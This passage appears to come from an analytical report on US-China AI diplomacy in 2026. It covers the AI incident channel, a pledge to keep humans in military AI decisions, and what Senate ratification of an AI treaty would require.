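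In September, China and the United States agreed on a dialogue about AI's risks and benefits and on "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents", according to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The White House announced the same two things but called the technology "super intelligence", and said both leaders had agreed to use that term. The Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) points out that it is unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other.

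In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. The next exchange was due in November, but it is unclear whether it took place.

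Before the September summit, the Heritage Foundation (2026) proposed judging it partly by whether it got China to carry out earlier commitments. That test is sensible and should apply to Washington too. Keeping the channel open is easy for either government, so doing so would be weak evidence of reliability, while letting it lapse would be stronger evidence of unreliability.

The channel would be most informative if one side used it to report an embarrassing accident that the other had not noticed. Observers could learn almost nothing from silence, because neither government has promised to report any particular event. Routine exchanges would help, since each would be a small test of whether the other side answers.

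A U.S.-China channel on AI incidents is unlikely to work for hostile acts. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude Code tool to automate most of a spying campaign against about thirty targets. Chinese officials would be very unlikely to report such an operation. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* recommends handling clearly hostile government acts outside the channel.

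Good tests of whether the AI safety channel will stay open would be a dispute over Taiwan for Beijing and a change of president for Washington. The two militaries also agreed in September to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, saw such steps as an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized", according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

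### Humans in military decisions

The day after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him applying the agreement first to "any military decisions", then to "major military actions", and later saying that no major operation should start without human involvement. These promises differ because if a commander orders an attack and a drone then picks its own targets, a human has started the operation but may not have made every military decision in it.

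China's published account is vaguer than Bessent's. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump* (2026), Xi calls for AI to remain under human control, but the article does not mention military decisions. In November 2024, by contrast, both governments published Xi's agreement with President Biden that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Until Beijing confirms Bessent's version, a forecaster should not count it as a Chinese promise.

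Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding will work. Even if both published the same text, an outsider could rarely tell whether an officer had considered a decision or just approved what the software suggested. Either military could also change its software without anyone noticing. If officials tried to define the understanding, though, their definitions could show how much each government was willing to give up. Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic and wants both sides to identify acceptable red lines. A government that named specific functions it would never hand over to AI would be giving up more than one that endorsed human control in general.

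### What an AI treaty would need in the Senate

Trump did not need the Senate's consent to set up the incident channel. A treaty limiting how companies train or release models would need the consent of two thirds of the senators present, and probably also a law requiring the companies to comply and admit inspectors.

The Chemical Weapons Convention is again the best precedent. The main chemical industry association supported it, and the Senate approved it in April 1997 by 74 votes to 26, with 28 conditions. Congress then took another 18 months to pass the law implementing it. AI companies would have more to lose than chemical companies did, and their opposition could easily keep a treaty from getting the votes it needs.

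Senators would probably ask whether American intelligence could detect cheating. Doubts about detection were one of the main objections to the test ban in 1999, and the most promising methods for detecting violations of an AI agreement are still unproven. Some senators might demand more spending on American AI in exchange for their votes, much as Republicans obtained money for nuclear weapons during the New START debate. They might also want a very short notice period for withdrawal, which would give Beijing another reason to doubt that the United States would stay.

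Congress could instead approve an agreement by ordinary majorities in both houses, as it did in 1972 with the first American-Soviet limits on long-range missiles. That would be easier, and Congress could include the approval in a law it would probably have to pass anyway. Some senators would object, because the Senate declared in 2010 that further arms reduction agreements should be treaties. Supporters could reply that a rule about training commercial software does not reduce arms.

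A president has some power to restrain AI companies without a new law. According to Dodge and Hochberg, the Commerce Department told Anthropic in June 2026 to treat its newest models as export-controlled, and the company withdrew them from public release. A president could use such powers to carry out an informal deal with Beijing, but the next president could drop the restrictions just as quickly.
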